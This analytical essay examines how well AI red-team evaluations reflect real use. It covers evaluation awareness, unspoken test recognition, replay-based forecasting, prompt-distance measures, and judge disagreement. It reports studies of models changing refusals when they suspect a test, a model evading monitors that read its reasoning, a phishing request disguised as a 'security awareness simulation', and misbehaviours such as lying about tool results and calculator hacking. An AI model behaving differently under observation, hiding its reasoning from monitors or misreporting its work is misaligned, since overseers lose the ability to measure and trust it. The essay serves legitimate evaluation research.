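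The comparison holds only in part. Orne's volunteers knew they were in an experiment and had to guess only its purpose. Nobody tells a chat model that it is being tested, so it has to infer both the test and its purpose from the text. The reason for guessing may differ too. A volunteer wants to please the scientist, whereas a model may have learned to guess during training, which rewards answers that score well with a grader. Feng and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for their results with OLMo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from several stages of training. The model's reasoning mentioned tests much more often after the final stage of reinforcement learning than before it.

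Model testers also have an advantage over psychologists, because they can send a model the same request five hundred times, with and without a suspicious cue, and no memory of the earlier attempts carries over.

### Identifying a test, mentioning it and acting on it

A model may be able to identify a test when asked. It may also mention the possibility unprompted, in the reasoning that many current models write before they answer. Finally, it may answer differently because it suspects a test, and only this directly biases the attack success rate. If the publisher's chatbot would label all fifty conversations as tests but would have given real readers the same answers, recognition has not changed the 24% success rate.

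The size of the bias depends on how often the model takes a conversation for a test, and on how much that changes its answers. Let a be the share of test conversations that it takes for a test, and b the same share among the real conversations that the test stands for. Let d be the change in the attack success rate when it does so. If d is the same in both settings,

bias = (a − b) × d.

Suppose that an attack's success rate falls by 10 percentage points when the model suspects a test, and that the model suspects one in every test conversation and in 5% of real ones. The measured success rate is then 9.5 points too low. There is no bias if suspicion doesn't affect the success rate, however obvious the test, or if the model suspects a test equally often in test and real conversations.

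### OpenAI's measurements on GPT-5.2

Williams and colleagues measured how often GPT-5.2 could identify a test and how often it mentioned one. They used real ChatGPT conversations, replays of such conversations, and six conventional sets of tests. To measure identification, they had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each complete conversation and classify it as real use or a test. Automated monitors searched GPT-5.2's original reasoning for explicit statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Another monitor looked for "metagaming", a broader category covering any reasoning about oversight or grading.

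| Source of the conversations | Approximate number | Identified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 300,000 | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replay | 224,000 (300,000 for mentions) | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 10,000 | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 1,000 | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
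| SWE-Bench (programming) | 3,000 | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 1,000 | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (questions and answers) | 360 | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (programming) | 809 | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

The classifying model seems to have relied mostly on format. In its reasoning, it cited obvious cues such as exam-style questions and requests to produce a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out a model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

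None of the six test sets consists of harmful requests, so the figures near 100% don't show how easily GPT-5.2 would recognise a red-team evaluation. A request for a phishing email, for example, doesn't necessarily look like a test. The replay figures also come from favourable conditions, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. The experiment didn't test whether a new model continuing an older model's conversations would detect that the earlier answers aren't in its usual style, which it might.

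A model can clearly identify a test without mentioning that it is one. GPT-5.2 could identify almost every AIME problem as a test, but its reasoning contained metagaming in only 1.5% of cases. The zeros for mentions are less surprising, since that monitor was limited to alignment tests. A model may have little reason to remark that it has been given a competition problem. It might deliberate more when it is unsure whether it is being tested. If so, making a crude test somewhat more realistic could increase mentions even as recognition falls.

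### Recognition that leaves no trace

A tester who checks a model's reasoning for mentions of a test can miss cases where the model recognizes the test without saying so and answers differently as a result. Montoya, Haskins and Adams (2026), in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained coding models to use type hints, optional labels in Python code, more often in test-like contexts. They then regenerated parts of the reasoning until their detector found no mention of a test. In their main model, type hints were still 7 percentage points more common in test-like contexts than in ordinary ones. In a smaller model, the gap was 65 points.

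Because the researchers deliberately trained this habit in, the result shows that silent recognition can happen but not how common it is. *Measuring non-verbalised eval awareness by implanting eval* describes similar experiments in which the models nearly always mentioned a test when they acted on recognising one, except when told to answer immediately without reasoning. Switching reasoning off to save money in a red-team evaluation therefore removes a useful warning sign.

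Newer models mention tests more often. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests in 10–15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1–3% for earlier models. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* reports that mentions roughly doubled between two versions of OLMo that differed only by about three weeks of extra reinforcement learning. If the newer version also refuses more harmful requests in a test, some of the improvement may come from recognising the test more often.

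A September update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability, and that readers should interpret it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reported more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra knew when it was being evaluated. According to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the model was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If that ability extends to its reasoning about being tested, counting how often it mentions a test will become a less reliable way to measure whether it recognizes one.

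### Whether recognition changes refusals

Most of the evidence from 2026 suggests that models refuse more harmful requests when they recognise a safety test, which makes them look safer than they are. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) tested four models in English and five Indian languages, with and without a cue that signals a safety evaluation. The cue raised refusals of harmful requests in every model and language, by an average of 13.8 percentage points. Refusals of harmless requests rose by only 3.9 points, so a general increase in refusals does not fully explain the effect. A cue that avoided the words "test" and "evaluation" also raised refusals. However, such cues may work partly as reminders to be careful, which a model that only suspects a test would not receive.

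A model's behavior seems to depend heavily on what it infers the test is for, as Orne would have expected. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, gave Qwen3-32B 55 harmful requests, 500 times each, and sorted the answers by what the reasoning mentioned. The model refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning mentioned no test, 42.6% when it described the user as testing the model's abilities, such as following complicated instructions, and 79.8% when it described the user as testing the model's limits.

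Across all the answers, the model refused 44.7% of the time, 10 points more than when it mentioned no test. Recognition probably accounts for only part of that gap, because the most alarming requests may provoke both suspicion and refusal. The gap would probably also shrink on a more typical list, because Zhuang and Aranguri chose these 55 requests for provoking the most suspicion. The difference between the two kinds of suspicion is better supported, because they compared answers to the same requests. The model complied 57% of the time when it suspected a test of its abilities and 25% when it suspected a test of its limits. They also inserted sentences about testing into the model's reasoning to establish the cause, but they give contradictory descriptions of the direction of the effect.

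Feng and colleagues looked for the cause inside the model QwQ-32B. They found the neurons (individual units of the network) whose activity differs most between sentences that mention a test and the rest of the reasoning. They then held these neurons at their average level from the rest of the reasoning. Doing this to 5,000 neurons almost eliminated mentions of tests. Doing it to 30,000 also made the model refuse fewer harmful requests, even in cases where it would never have mentioned a test. In those cases, its refusal rate fell from 56.5% to 46.4%, compared with 54.5% when randomly chosen neurons were held instead.

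The missing words explained only 4–10% of the fall in refusals and may have explained none of it. About half of the fall occurred because the same neurons contribute directly to refusing. At most 39–47% came from weaker unspoken recognition. Attributing the whole fall to evaluation awareness would therefore overestimate d by a factor of about two or more.

The same caution applies to similar experiments on other models. The FAR.AI talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes how Anthropic suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. It may have misbehaved more because it was less able to recognize the tests, but the features may also have restrained it directly.

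Recognising a test can also make a model more compliant. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, point out that a model may help with a harmful request more readily if it infers that nothing real is at stake. Jonnalagadda (2026), however, found that five of six models refused more often when prompts looked like tests. Telling the models outright that they were being tested raised refusals in one, lowered them in another and had no effect on the other four. Being tested may not affect those four, or they may already have recognised the prompts as tests. A tester who adds a cue to see whether recognition changes a model's behaviour should therefore start with requests that the model takes to be real.

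### Making tests harder to recognise

Testers can rewrite the parts of a test that look artificial. Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated audits, uses one model to play the user and probe another. *Vocalized awareness gap* notes that Petri 2.0 tracks how often the audited model mentions being tested and tries to make this less frequent. This is useful, but it misses cases where the model recognizes a test without saying so. A tester could therefore also ask a separate model to classify the conversations, as Williams and colleagues did.

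More detail doesn't necessarily make a test harder to recognise. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* examined scenarios in which an AI agent has an opportunity to misbehave, and found that whether models recognised the test depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the scenario was. When instructions to reflect on their own thinking were removed, even capable models stopped recognising the test. If the same holds for chatbots, the publisher would gain little from giving its simulated reader personal details such as a name and a home town, and would do better to make sure that the reader asks for something a real reader would want.

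Testers can also start from real messages. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) claims that many of the company's conventional tests avoid the problem because they come from real traffic. The claim is plausible, and the approach suits red-teaming because a company can pick out harmful messages that people really sent. But none of the six test sets in the table is of this kind, so the published figures don't show how well the approach works.

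AI agents are harder to deceive because a test has to imitate everything they can interact with. When Williams and colleagues replayed programming sessions by OpenAI employees, they had GPT-5.4 simulate the results of commands that GPT-5.5 issued. Another model saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and tried to pick the real one. At first, the simulation fooled it only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past results and read-only access to network services. A red team that invents an attack would lack one of these aids because it has no original session to give the simulator.

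Suppressing recognition inside the model is the most direct approach, but it is difficult to do without changing other behavior. Feng and colleagues restored about half of the refusals lost to suppression by preserving the neurons' direct contribution to refusing while still suppressing mentions of a test. A tester who skips that step may report a model as more dangerous than it is. Zhuang and Aranguri found that steering Qwen3-32B away from recognition with a standard technique also changed which kinds of suspicion remained. Among answers that still mentioned a test, the share that didn't specify its purpose rose from 18.5% to 41.9%. Two interventions that remove the same number of mentions could therefore affect refusals differently.

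### When a real attack looks like a test

In a good red-team evaluation, the victim model suspects a test as often as it does in the real conversations concerned. That rate, b, may be well above zero for attacks, because a model that reasons "the user is testing my boundaries" is often right about a real attacker. For example, it would have been right about the lab that tried twelve thousand ways of extracting Claude's reasoning.

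Some attackers also use a test as a cover story. In ADVERSA, GPT-5.2 wrote a phishing email for a supposed "security awareness simulation", and the suggestion that the exercise was harmless may have helped the attacker. A real fraudster can make the same claim, so a tester who removed all such messages to make the evaluation harder to recognise would leave out a realistic attack.

OpenAI's figure of 5.4% is therefore the wrong target for a red team, because it averages over ordinary conversations, very few of which are attacks. Suppose a model suspects a test in 60% of red-team conversations and 50% of real attacks, and that suspicion lowers the attack success rate by 20 percentage points. The measured rate is then only 2 points too low. If the tester eliminated suspicion entirely, the measured rate would be 10 points too high, because the model would still suspect a test in half of real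 attacks.

Even with a false-positive rate of 5.4%, a model that behaves differently in tests would also behave differently with some real users. If one conversation in a thousand is a test, then out of 100,000 conversations GPT-5.2 would correctly identify about 100 tests and mistake about 5,400 real conversations for tests. A model that became more cautious whenever it classified a conversation as a test would do so mostly with real users, many of them students asking about homework.

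A company could estimate b for attacks by running the same classifier on conversations from accounts it has banned for misuse, although the attackers it caught may have been the most obvious ones. It could then adjust the red-team conversations until the classifier flags about the same share of them, and check that the model suspects the same kind of test in both sets. Matching the overall share isn't enough if the model suspects a test of its limits when talking to attackers but an exam when it sees the red team's tidy formatting.

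## Comparing tests with real traffic and with later behaviour

If a model suspects a test as often in red-team conversations as in real attacks, the two are alike in one respect. Testers can compare them more broadly by measuring how much the test prompts differ from real ones, by checking whether a model can tell which of two conversations is simulated and which is real, or by forecasting how a model will behave after release and comparing the forecast with counts of what it does. A test can pass any of these checks and still be unrealistic in a way that the check can't detect.

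### Distance between sets of prompts

To measure the distance between prompts, a computer first turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. Kaur does this in two ways. TF-IDF counts the words in a prompt and gives more weight to words that are rare in the whole collection. A sentence embedding comes from a neural network trained to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. "How do I open a lock without the key?" and "ways to pick a padlock" share almost no words, so their TF-IDF vectors are nearly unrelated, but their embeddings should be close. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

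Kaur applied both techniques to the AdvBench and HarmBench sets of harmful requests and to 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another (0.18 by TF-IDF and 0.19 by embedding) as they were to the user queries (0.057 and 0.055).

This gap is partly due to the variety of real queries. People ask chatbots about recipes, spreadsheets and homework, so two ordinary queries picked at random probably have little in common. If their typical similarity is also about 0.055, a benchmark of randomly chosen user queries would score about 0.055 against the rest. We would need to measure the similarity between ordinary queries to know whether AdvBench is unusually far from real use.

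Kaur also measured the distance between whole sets of prompts. AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the user queries (0.014 to 0.020). Kaur concludes that the two benchmarks together don't show where users' queries lie. But these distances seem to be a weak measure of realism, since two lists written for the same purpose are about as far apart as harmful requests and ordinary chat.

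More importantly, as Kaur stresses, attack traffic differs from ordinary traffic. The publisher's fifty attempts to learn a murderer's name would be far from most messages on its website, which might be about delivery times and reading order, but they could still closely resemble messages from a reader who wants a spoiler. Kaur therefore wants testers to report a separate distance for each part of the traffic, including deliberate attacks and their translated, encoded and role-play variants. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to measure against, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

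Prompt distance also does not measure anything that happens after the prompt, including how answers are scored. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) reports that the scoring method supplied with one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, marked 97% of answers as unsafe. Four other benchmarks' scoring methods gave rates between 12% and 45% on the same prompts, so the results differed even though the prompt distance was zero.

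### Why a clean result needs a linking assumption

Suppose a tester draws prompts from a distribution Q and finds no failures, while real users' prompts follow a distribution P. Let A be the set of prompts on which the model fails. The failure rate in the test is Q(A), the chance that a test prompt falls in A, and the failure rate in use is P(A). Kaur's proof uses the fact that A can be any set of prompts, including one that the tester almost never samples and users send almost all the time, so Q(A) can be close to zero while P(A) is close to one. For example, a tester who writes only in English would miss the failures of the publisher's chatbot that gives away endings only in Portuguese.

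Any conclusion about P therefore needs a linking assumption, which is a premise about how P and Q are related. A simple one is that no kind of prompt is more than w times as common in use as in the test. It follows that

P(A) ≤ w × Q(A).

Kaur calculates that a test with no failures in 520 prompts puts Q(A) below 0.57% with 95% confidence. The failure rate in use is then below 5.7% if w is 10, but if w is 200 the limit is above 100% and therefore useless. No finite w gives a valid limit if users send anything that the test could never include. An average similarity such as 0.055 can't be used to determine w, because a small group of prompts missing from the test hardly changes the average.

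A clean result doesn't necessarily extend to prompts similar to those in the test, because a model can give opposite answers to two prompts that mean nearly the same thing. As Kaur points out, published attacks have succeeded by putting a refused request into the past tense or another language.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes the link one category at a time, using WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, to estimate how often users ask for each kind of content:

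calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence among user queries.

Refusal rates on the benchmark were similar for sexual content and for violence and extremism. After the adjustment, the estimated frequency for sexual content was about ten times higher, because users ask for it more. The adjustment corrects the proportions between categories, but it assumes that, within a category, a model refuses users' requests as often as the benchmark's. Benchmark requests are often blunter than users' requests, so the model may refuse them more often.

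### Telling a simulation from the real thing

A discriminator test compares simulated conversations with real ones without using a measure of distance. The tester shows a person or model one of each, in random order, and asks which is real. If the discriminator can't tell them apart, it will pick the simulated one half the time.

Williams and colleagues used this test on the replayed programming sessions described in the previous section. The simulated ending passed for the real one 11.6% of the time at first and 49.5% once the simulator had all its aids. Each aid helped on its own. The simulator is necessary because a coding agent may issue hundreds of commands in a session, and letting an unreleased model run them on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to forecast. The discriminator was a copy of GPT-5.4 with written instructions. The researchers revised the instructions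 for both the simulator and the discriminator over eight rounds, so the improvement doesn't just reflect tuning the simulator against a fixed discriminator.

A simulation can score near 50% even if a few of its sessions are unconvincing. If 1% of the simulated sessions were obviously fake and the rest were perfect, an ideal discriminator would be right every time on that 1% and would guess on the rest. It would mistake the simulation for real traffic in 0.99 × 50%, or 49.5%, of pairs. Serious misbehaviour is often much rarer than one session in a hundred, so the sessions that matter most could all be unconvincing without visibly lowering the score.

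The score also depends on the discriminator's skill. In this experiment, GPT-5.4 produced the real endings and GPT-5.5 the simulated ones, so the endings differed in their author as well as in their command results. The discriminator scored 49.5%, so it used neither difference. The two models may write too similarly for a single ending to reveal its author, but a stronger discriminator might have told them apart.

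Later scores are somewhat lower. GPT-5.6 Sol, used as the discriminator, chose the simulated session over the original 42% of the time in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and 42.6% of the time in its GPT-6 Astra System Card. In the Astra simulation, which covered 54,218 tasks, monitors found signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of Astra's sessions and 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, compared with 0.76% of the original sessions. OpenAI considers the 42.6% figure more informative than this comparison of awareness rates, because several models produced the original sessions.

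The objection is fair, since Astra may mention tests more often than older models wherever it runs. But the discriminator's score doesn't settle the question, because GPT-5.6 Sol could miss a flaw that Astra notices. Applying the same monitor to Astra's real sessions after release would show how much of the 9.6% comes from the simulation. OpenAI checked whether awareness of being tested explained Astra's better behaviour in the simulation. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 73. Among tasks where neither model's reasoning showed awareness, it received about 57% fewer. Stated awareness therefore doesn't explain the improvement, although unstated awareness might.

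This kind of discriminator test can't detect an unrealistic mix of tasks, because both versions of a conversation start from the same real opening. A red team usually has no real opening to use. The publisher could instead pair each simulated attack with a conversation in which a real reader tried to get the same novel's ending, and ask a discriminator which is real. This would show whether the attacker writes like a reader, but not whether it asks about a realistic mix of novels.

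Some simulations are useful even if a discriminator could easily tell them from real traffic. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests customer-service agents with simulated customers and made-up results for calls to its internal tools. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes. The simulations exposed failed calls to those tools and a server that lacked the software to interpret such calls. Nubank uses them to improve an agent before customers see it, and relies on live evaluation to decide whether to deploy it.

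### Forecasting GPT-5.4's behaviour

Forecasting is the most direct of these checks because it compares a test with the behaviour the tester wants to know about. Williams and colleagues used replay to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. The researchers then measured the real rates in about 700,000 conversations from a two-week period starting a week after release.

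The team registered its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release, and revised them on April 20 after improving the replay software. The revision came after the release, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21.

Williams and colleagues compared replay with two simpler methods. The first was to assume that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 had. The second used OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are real user prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI reports results on these prompts in its system cards and uses them in decisions about launching models. The prompts cover nine of the 20 categories. The table gives some of the forecasts, in cases per 100,000 answers.

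| Kind of misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Replay forecast | Forecast from challenging prompts | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 23.7 | 15.9 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 13.3 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 11.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 110.2 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | None | 206.8 |
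| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | None | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | None | 35.2 |

Replay correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple, and its forecast for violent crime was almost exactly right. Its worst failure was the 21-fold error on calculator hacking mentioned earlier, where it predicted a large fall but the rate tripled. Williams and colleagues suspect that their replay software generated answers differently from the real product, and say they have since fixed this.

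Replay predicted the direction of large changes better than the challenging prompts did. Across the releases of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, there were 13 cases in which the rate in a category covered by both methods changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and the challenging prompts in seven. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, and of those, replay was correct in all four and the challenging prompts in two. The other nine come from studies done after the outcomes were available.

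Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concern extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the score on them was zero each time and predicted no change. Williams and colleagues count these ties as wrong. Without those three cases, replay would be right nine times out of ten and the challenging prompts seven, a much less impressive lead. On the 14 smaller changes, replay was right eight times and the challenging prompts nine times. Changes that small may be mostly noise, but the evidence for replay's advantage comes from only a few cases.

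### Comparing the forecasts with no change

Replay did not forecast GPT-5.4's rates better overall than the assumption of no change. The registered comparison used a score based on how surprising the outcome would be if the forecast were right. For a forecast p and K cases in N conversations, it is

score = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N,

and lower is better. Replay had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse because of its large errors on fabricated facts and calculator hacking. The test of whether replay was better gave a p-value of 0.66, which is no support at all.

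A no-change forecast is hard to improve on when most rates change little from one model to the next, and replay has errors of its own even when the true rate stays the same. Replay came closer than the no-change forecast in only three of the nine categories whose rates changed by less than a factor of 1.5, but in eight of the 11 with larger changes.

The eight out of 11 result overstates how well replay would work in practice. A no-change forecast's error equals the size of the change, so choosing the categories with large changes means choosing those where that forecast does worst. A developer also can't know before release which categories these will be. But a developer who already has last month's rates mainly wants a warning when something is about to get worse, which a no-change forecast can't provide. Replay would have given OpenAI a warning about lying about tools, but false reassurance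 about calculator hacking.

The scoring rule also gives most of the weight to common problems. Replay's forecast was too low by a factor of 3.5 for extremism and by a factor of 2.5 for fabricated facts. Relative to a perfect forecast, the error on fabricated facts worsens the score about forty times as much, because fabricated facts are so much more common. That weighting suits estimates of the total number of incidents. A red team, however, cares more about help with an attack than about an invented fact, so the results for separate categories are more relevant to it than the overall score.

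Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of forecast and real rates, across 60 combinations of category and release. This is less impressive than it sounds because the rates run from less than one to several hundred per 100,000. With a range that wide, any method that distinguishes common problems from rare ones will correlate strongly with the outcome, and assuming that rates don't change would probably do so too. OpenAI's summary of the work gives a more useful figure, a median error of a factor of 1.5.

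Even a perfect forecast wouldn't show that the measurements are right. The same AI judge scores the replayed answers and the real ones, so any kind of harm it always misses will go uncounted in both. The real rates also change while a model is in use. For a typical category, they varied more during that time than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's product changes may explain some of this.

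A developer can check its forecasts only if it keeps its methods stable until the outcomes are known. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI says it couldn't fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had changed its simulation so much in the meantime. It did get rough confirmation for GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation had suggested that this model would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI found increases of similar size when it monitored its own staff's real sessions.

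### Why challenging prompts predicted worse

The way prompts are selected for the set causes part of the problem. Suppose the publisher saves the 20 questions that got last year's chatbot to reveal a murderer, and that each works half the time. If it asks the same chatbot those questions again, only about ten will work, so the chatbot will seem to have halved its failures even though it hasn't changed. A new model gets the same advantage over the model whose failures filled the set, even before its developer trains it to handle such prompts. In the GPT-6 Astra System Card, OpenAI expects this effect in a related test, where older models do worse on a fixed set of jailbreaks that attackers had developed against earlier models.

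A fixed set of prompts can also stop producing failures. GPT-5.2 failed 7.7% of the challenging prompts about non-violent crime and GPT-5.4 failed none, so the forecast fell to 0.7 per 100,000, but the real rate barely changed. GPT-5.4 was evidently better at the hard cases in the set, but most of the real failures must have come from other requests. The extremism prompts had already stopped producing failures with GPT-5, while the real rate rose, fell and rose again over the next three releases.

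Converting test scores to forecasts added further error. For each category, Williams and colleagues fitted a straight line relating the logarithm of the failure rate on the test prompts to the logarithm of the real rate. They had only three earlier models to fit each line to, so one odd value could change its slope a lot. Replay needs no conversion, because the share of bad answers in the replay is the forecast.

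Replay predicted GPT-5.4's rates better than the challenging prompts did in six of nine categories. Nearly all of its advantage in the average score came from sexual content, non-violent crime and extremism. The researchers corrected an error in the competing forecasts, which made the challenging prompts look better and raised the p-value from 0.006 to 0.047. They made this correction after seeing the outcomes, and they say the result should not count as confirmation.

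OpenAI presents the challenging prompts as a way to compare models and find remaining weaknesses. Predicting rates was never their main purpose. According to the Astra card, the company deliberately made the prompts difficult, and their error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". It would therefore be unfair to criticise them for failing to predict the real rate of sexual content.

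Predicting whether harm will rise or fall is closer to what people use these tests for. Readers of a system card may well take a better score on the extremism or crime prompts as a sign that users will get less harmful help from the new model. In the three releases, this inference was right in 16 of 27 cases, compared with about half for guessing. A better score is therefore only weak evidence that harm will become less common, though it is good evidence that the model handles those particular prompts better.

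### WildChat as a public substitute

Outside researchers can replay public conversations in place of ChatGPT's private ones. WildChat contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, with people who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for letting the collectors publish their chats. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last answer in 100,000 of them. The misbehaviour rates estimated from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's recent data. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat estimates correctly predicted which would do better.

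*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and 19 kinds of misbehaviour. The estimated rates had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rates. WildChat could also reveal behaviours that the models in the original conversations didn't have. When GPT-5.1 rewrote the answers, calculator hacking appeared at a similar rate to real use, although no earlier answer in WildChat contained an example to copy.

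The method did much worse on agentic behaviour, where models use tools and work through long tasks. For six such categories, including lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. Since nearly all estimates were within a factor of 11, a few very large errors probably account for most of that figure. The weakness is still unsurprising, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages and 3% are only a greeting, which gives a model few chances to lie about a long task. The real rates in this study also came from ChatGPT, so it doesn't show how well WildChat would predict a coding agent's behaviour.

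Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the judge raised the average error for dishonesty and similar problems only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, presumably because a judge who can't see a model's doubts can't easily tell that the model hid them.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. GPT-5.4 checked the models' answers to 10,000 prompts and flagged any it judged to contain something misaligned. Eleven of these models also had scores from Anthropic's auditing tool Petri, which generates high-stakes situations in which a model might deceive people or resist oversight. The two methods agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models.

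One explanation is that a model's conduct in ordinary chats predicts its conduct when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll offer a more cautious explanation, that everyday faults such as making things up or complying too readily may drive Petri's overall scores too. In that case, both methods measure general quality and reveal little about rare, serious failures. They don't know which explanation is right. Comparing WildChat's ranking with Petri's results on only its most serious scenarios would help to settle this.

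### Rare attacks in ordinary traffic

All these forecasts concern ordinary use, and only a few of the 20 categories come close to deliberate misuse. For GPT-5.4, the real rate of help with non-violent crime was 11.4 per 100,000 answers. This rate combines how often people ask with how often the model complies, so it isn't an attack success rate. The same figure could come from 20 requests of which 57% succeed, or from 1,000 requests of which 1.1% succeed. A red team would consider the model weak in the first case and strong in the second. To measure requests and compliance separately, a company would have to count the harmful requests the model refused as well as those it granted.

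A combined rate can also change for reasons unrelated to the model's safety. If a company bans a thousand fraudsters, the rate falls even if the model helps the remaining ones as readily as before. If a new model attracts more criminals because it writes better malware, the rate may rise although the model refuses a larger share of their requests.

Serious attacks may not appear in a sample of real traffic. OpenAI estimates that its method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Sampling more conversations helps, but slowly, and OpenAI's data leave out several ways of using its models that a careful attacker might prefer. WildChat probably misses more of these attacks, because its users knew that strangers would read their conversations, which should have put off anyone planning a crime.

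Williams and colleagues suggest sampling suspicious conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose a classifier flags 10,000 of a company's ten million conversations, or 0.1%. The company replays 5,000 of the flagged conversations with a new model and finds 500 harmful answers, a rate of 10%. It also replays 5,000 unflagged conversations and finds none. Flagged conversations therefore contribute 0.1% × 10%, or 10 harmful answers per 100,000 conversations. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would probably have included only one or two harmful answers.

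The correction works less well for attacks that the classifier misses. Even if a sample of 5,000 unflagged conversations contains no harmful answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 60 per 100,000, six times the amount found among the flagged conversations. The company would have a good estimate of how the new model responds to obvious attackers but not to subtle ones. It could fill part of this gap by having experts read some of the unflagged conversations from accounts it later banned.

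The most useful data for a red team would be complete records of real attacks, including each refusal and the attacker's next message. The records would also need to link conversations held by the same person, since an attacker can split a goal between several chats. Testers could then measure how much their prompts differ from real attacks, check whether a discriminator can tell their simulated attacker from a real one, and forecast how often each kind of attack will succeed against a new model. So far, published results include such comparisons and forecasts only for ordinary use.

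Companies can't publish such records openly because they contain private information and working attacks. Kaur proposes that independent bodies maintain unpublished test sets under controlled access, and the same arrangement could work for these records. Companies would have to note how they found each conversation, whether through a classifier, a tip from another company or a random check. Otherwise, testers couldn't tell whether a kind of attack is rare in the collection because few people try it or because companies rarely detect it.

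## Judge disagreement as a result or as noise

Even with complete records of real attacks, testers would still need a judge to decide which attacks succeeded. When several judges score the same answer differently, testers can publish the disagreement as a finding, or treat it as measurement error and try to remove it. Owiredu-Ashley argues in the ADVERSA study for publishing it, because disagreement between judges is "not noise to be averaged away", while Chouldechova and colleagues provide the mathematics for removing it.

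### The argument for reporting disagreement

ADVERSA's three judges disagreed about how to score GPT-5.2's first refusal to write a phishing email. Claude and GPT-5.2 gave it a 1, which means an explicit refusal with no relevant content. Gemini gave it a 2, which means a reply that declines but acknowledges the topic or offers alternatives, on the grounds that the reply had acknowledged the context of security awareness. The other two judges found no relevant acknowledgement. Owiredu-Ashley considers both readings defensible.

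The argument for treating judge disagreement as a result is that success criteria have unclear boundaries, so competent judges can disagree about borderline answers without either being wrong. A majority vote hides this disagreement because a two-to-one split produces the same verdict as a unanimous panel. On this view, testers should publish the disagreement because it shows where the criterion is unclear.

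The boundaries of undesirable behaviour are often unclear. Chouldechova and colleagues find that studies seldom define it clearly, and people dispute the definitions of harms such as stereotyping and hate speech. Taking a vote also hides disagreement between judges, but a tester can avoid this by publishing every judge's score, as ADVERSA does.

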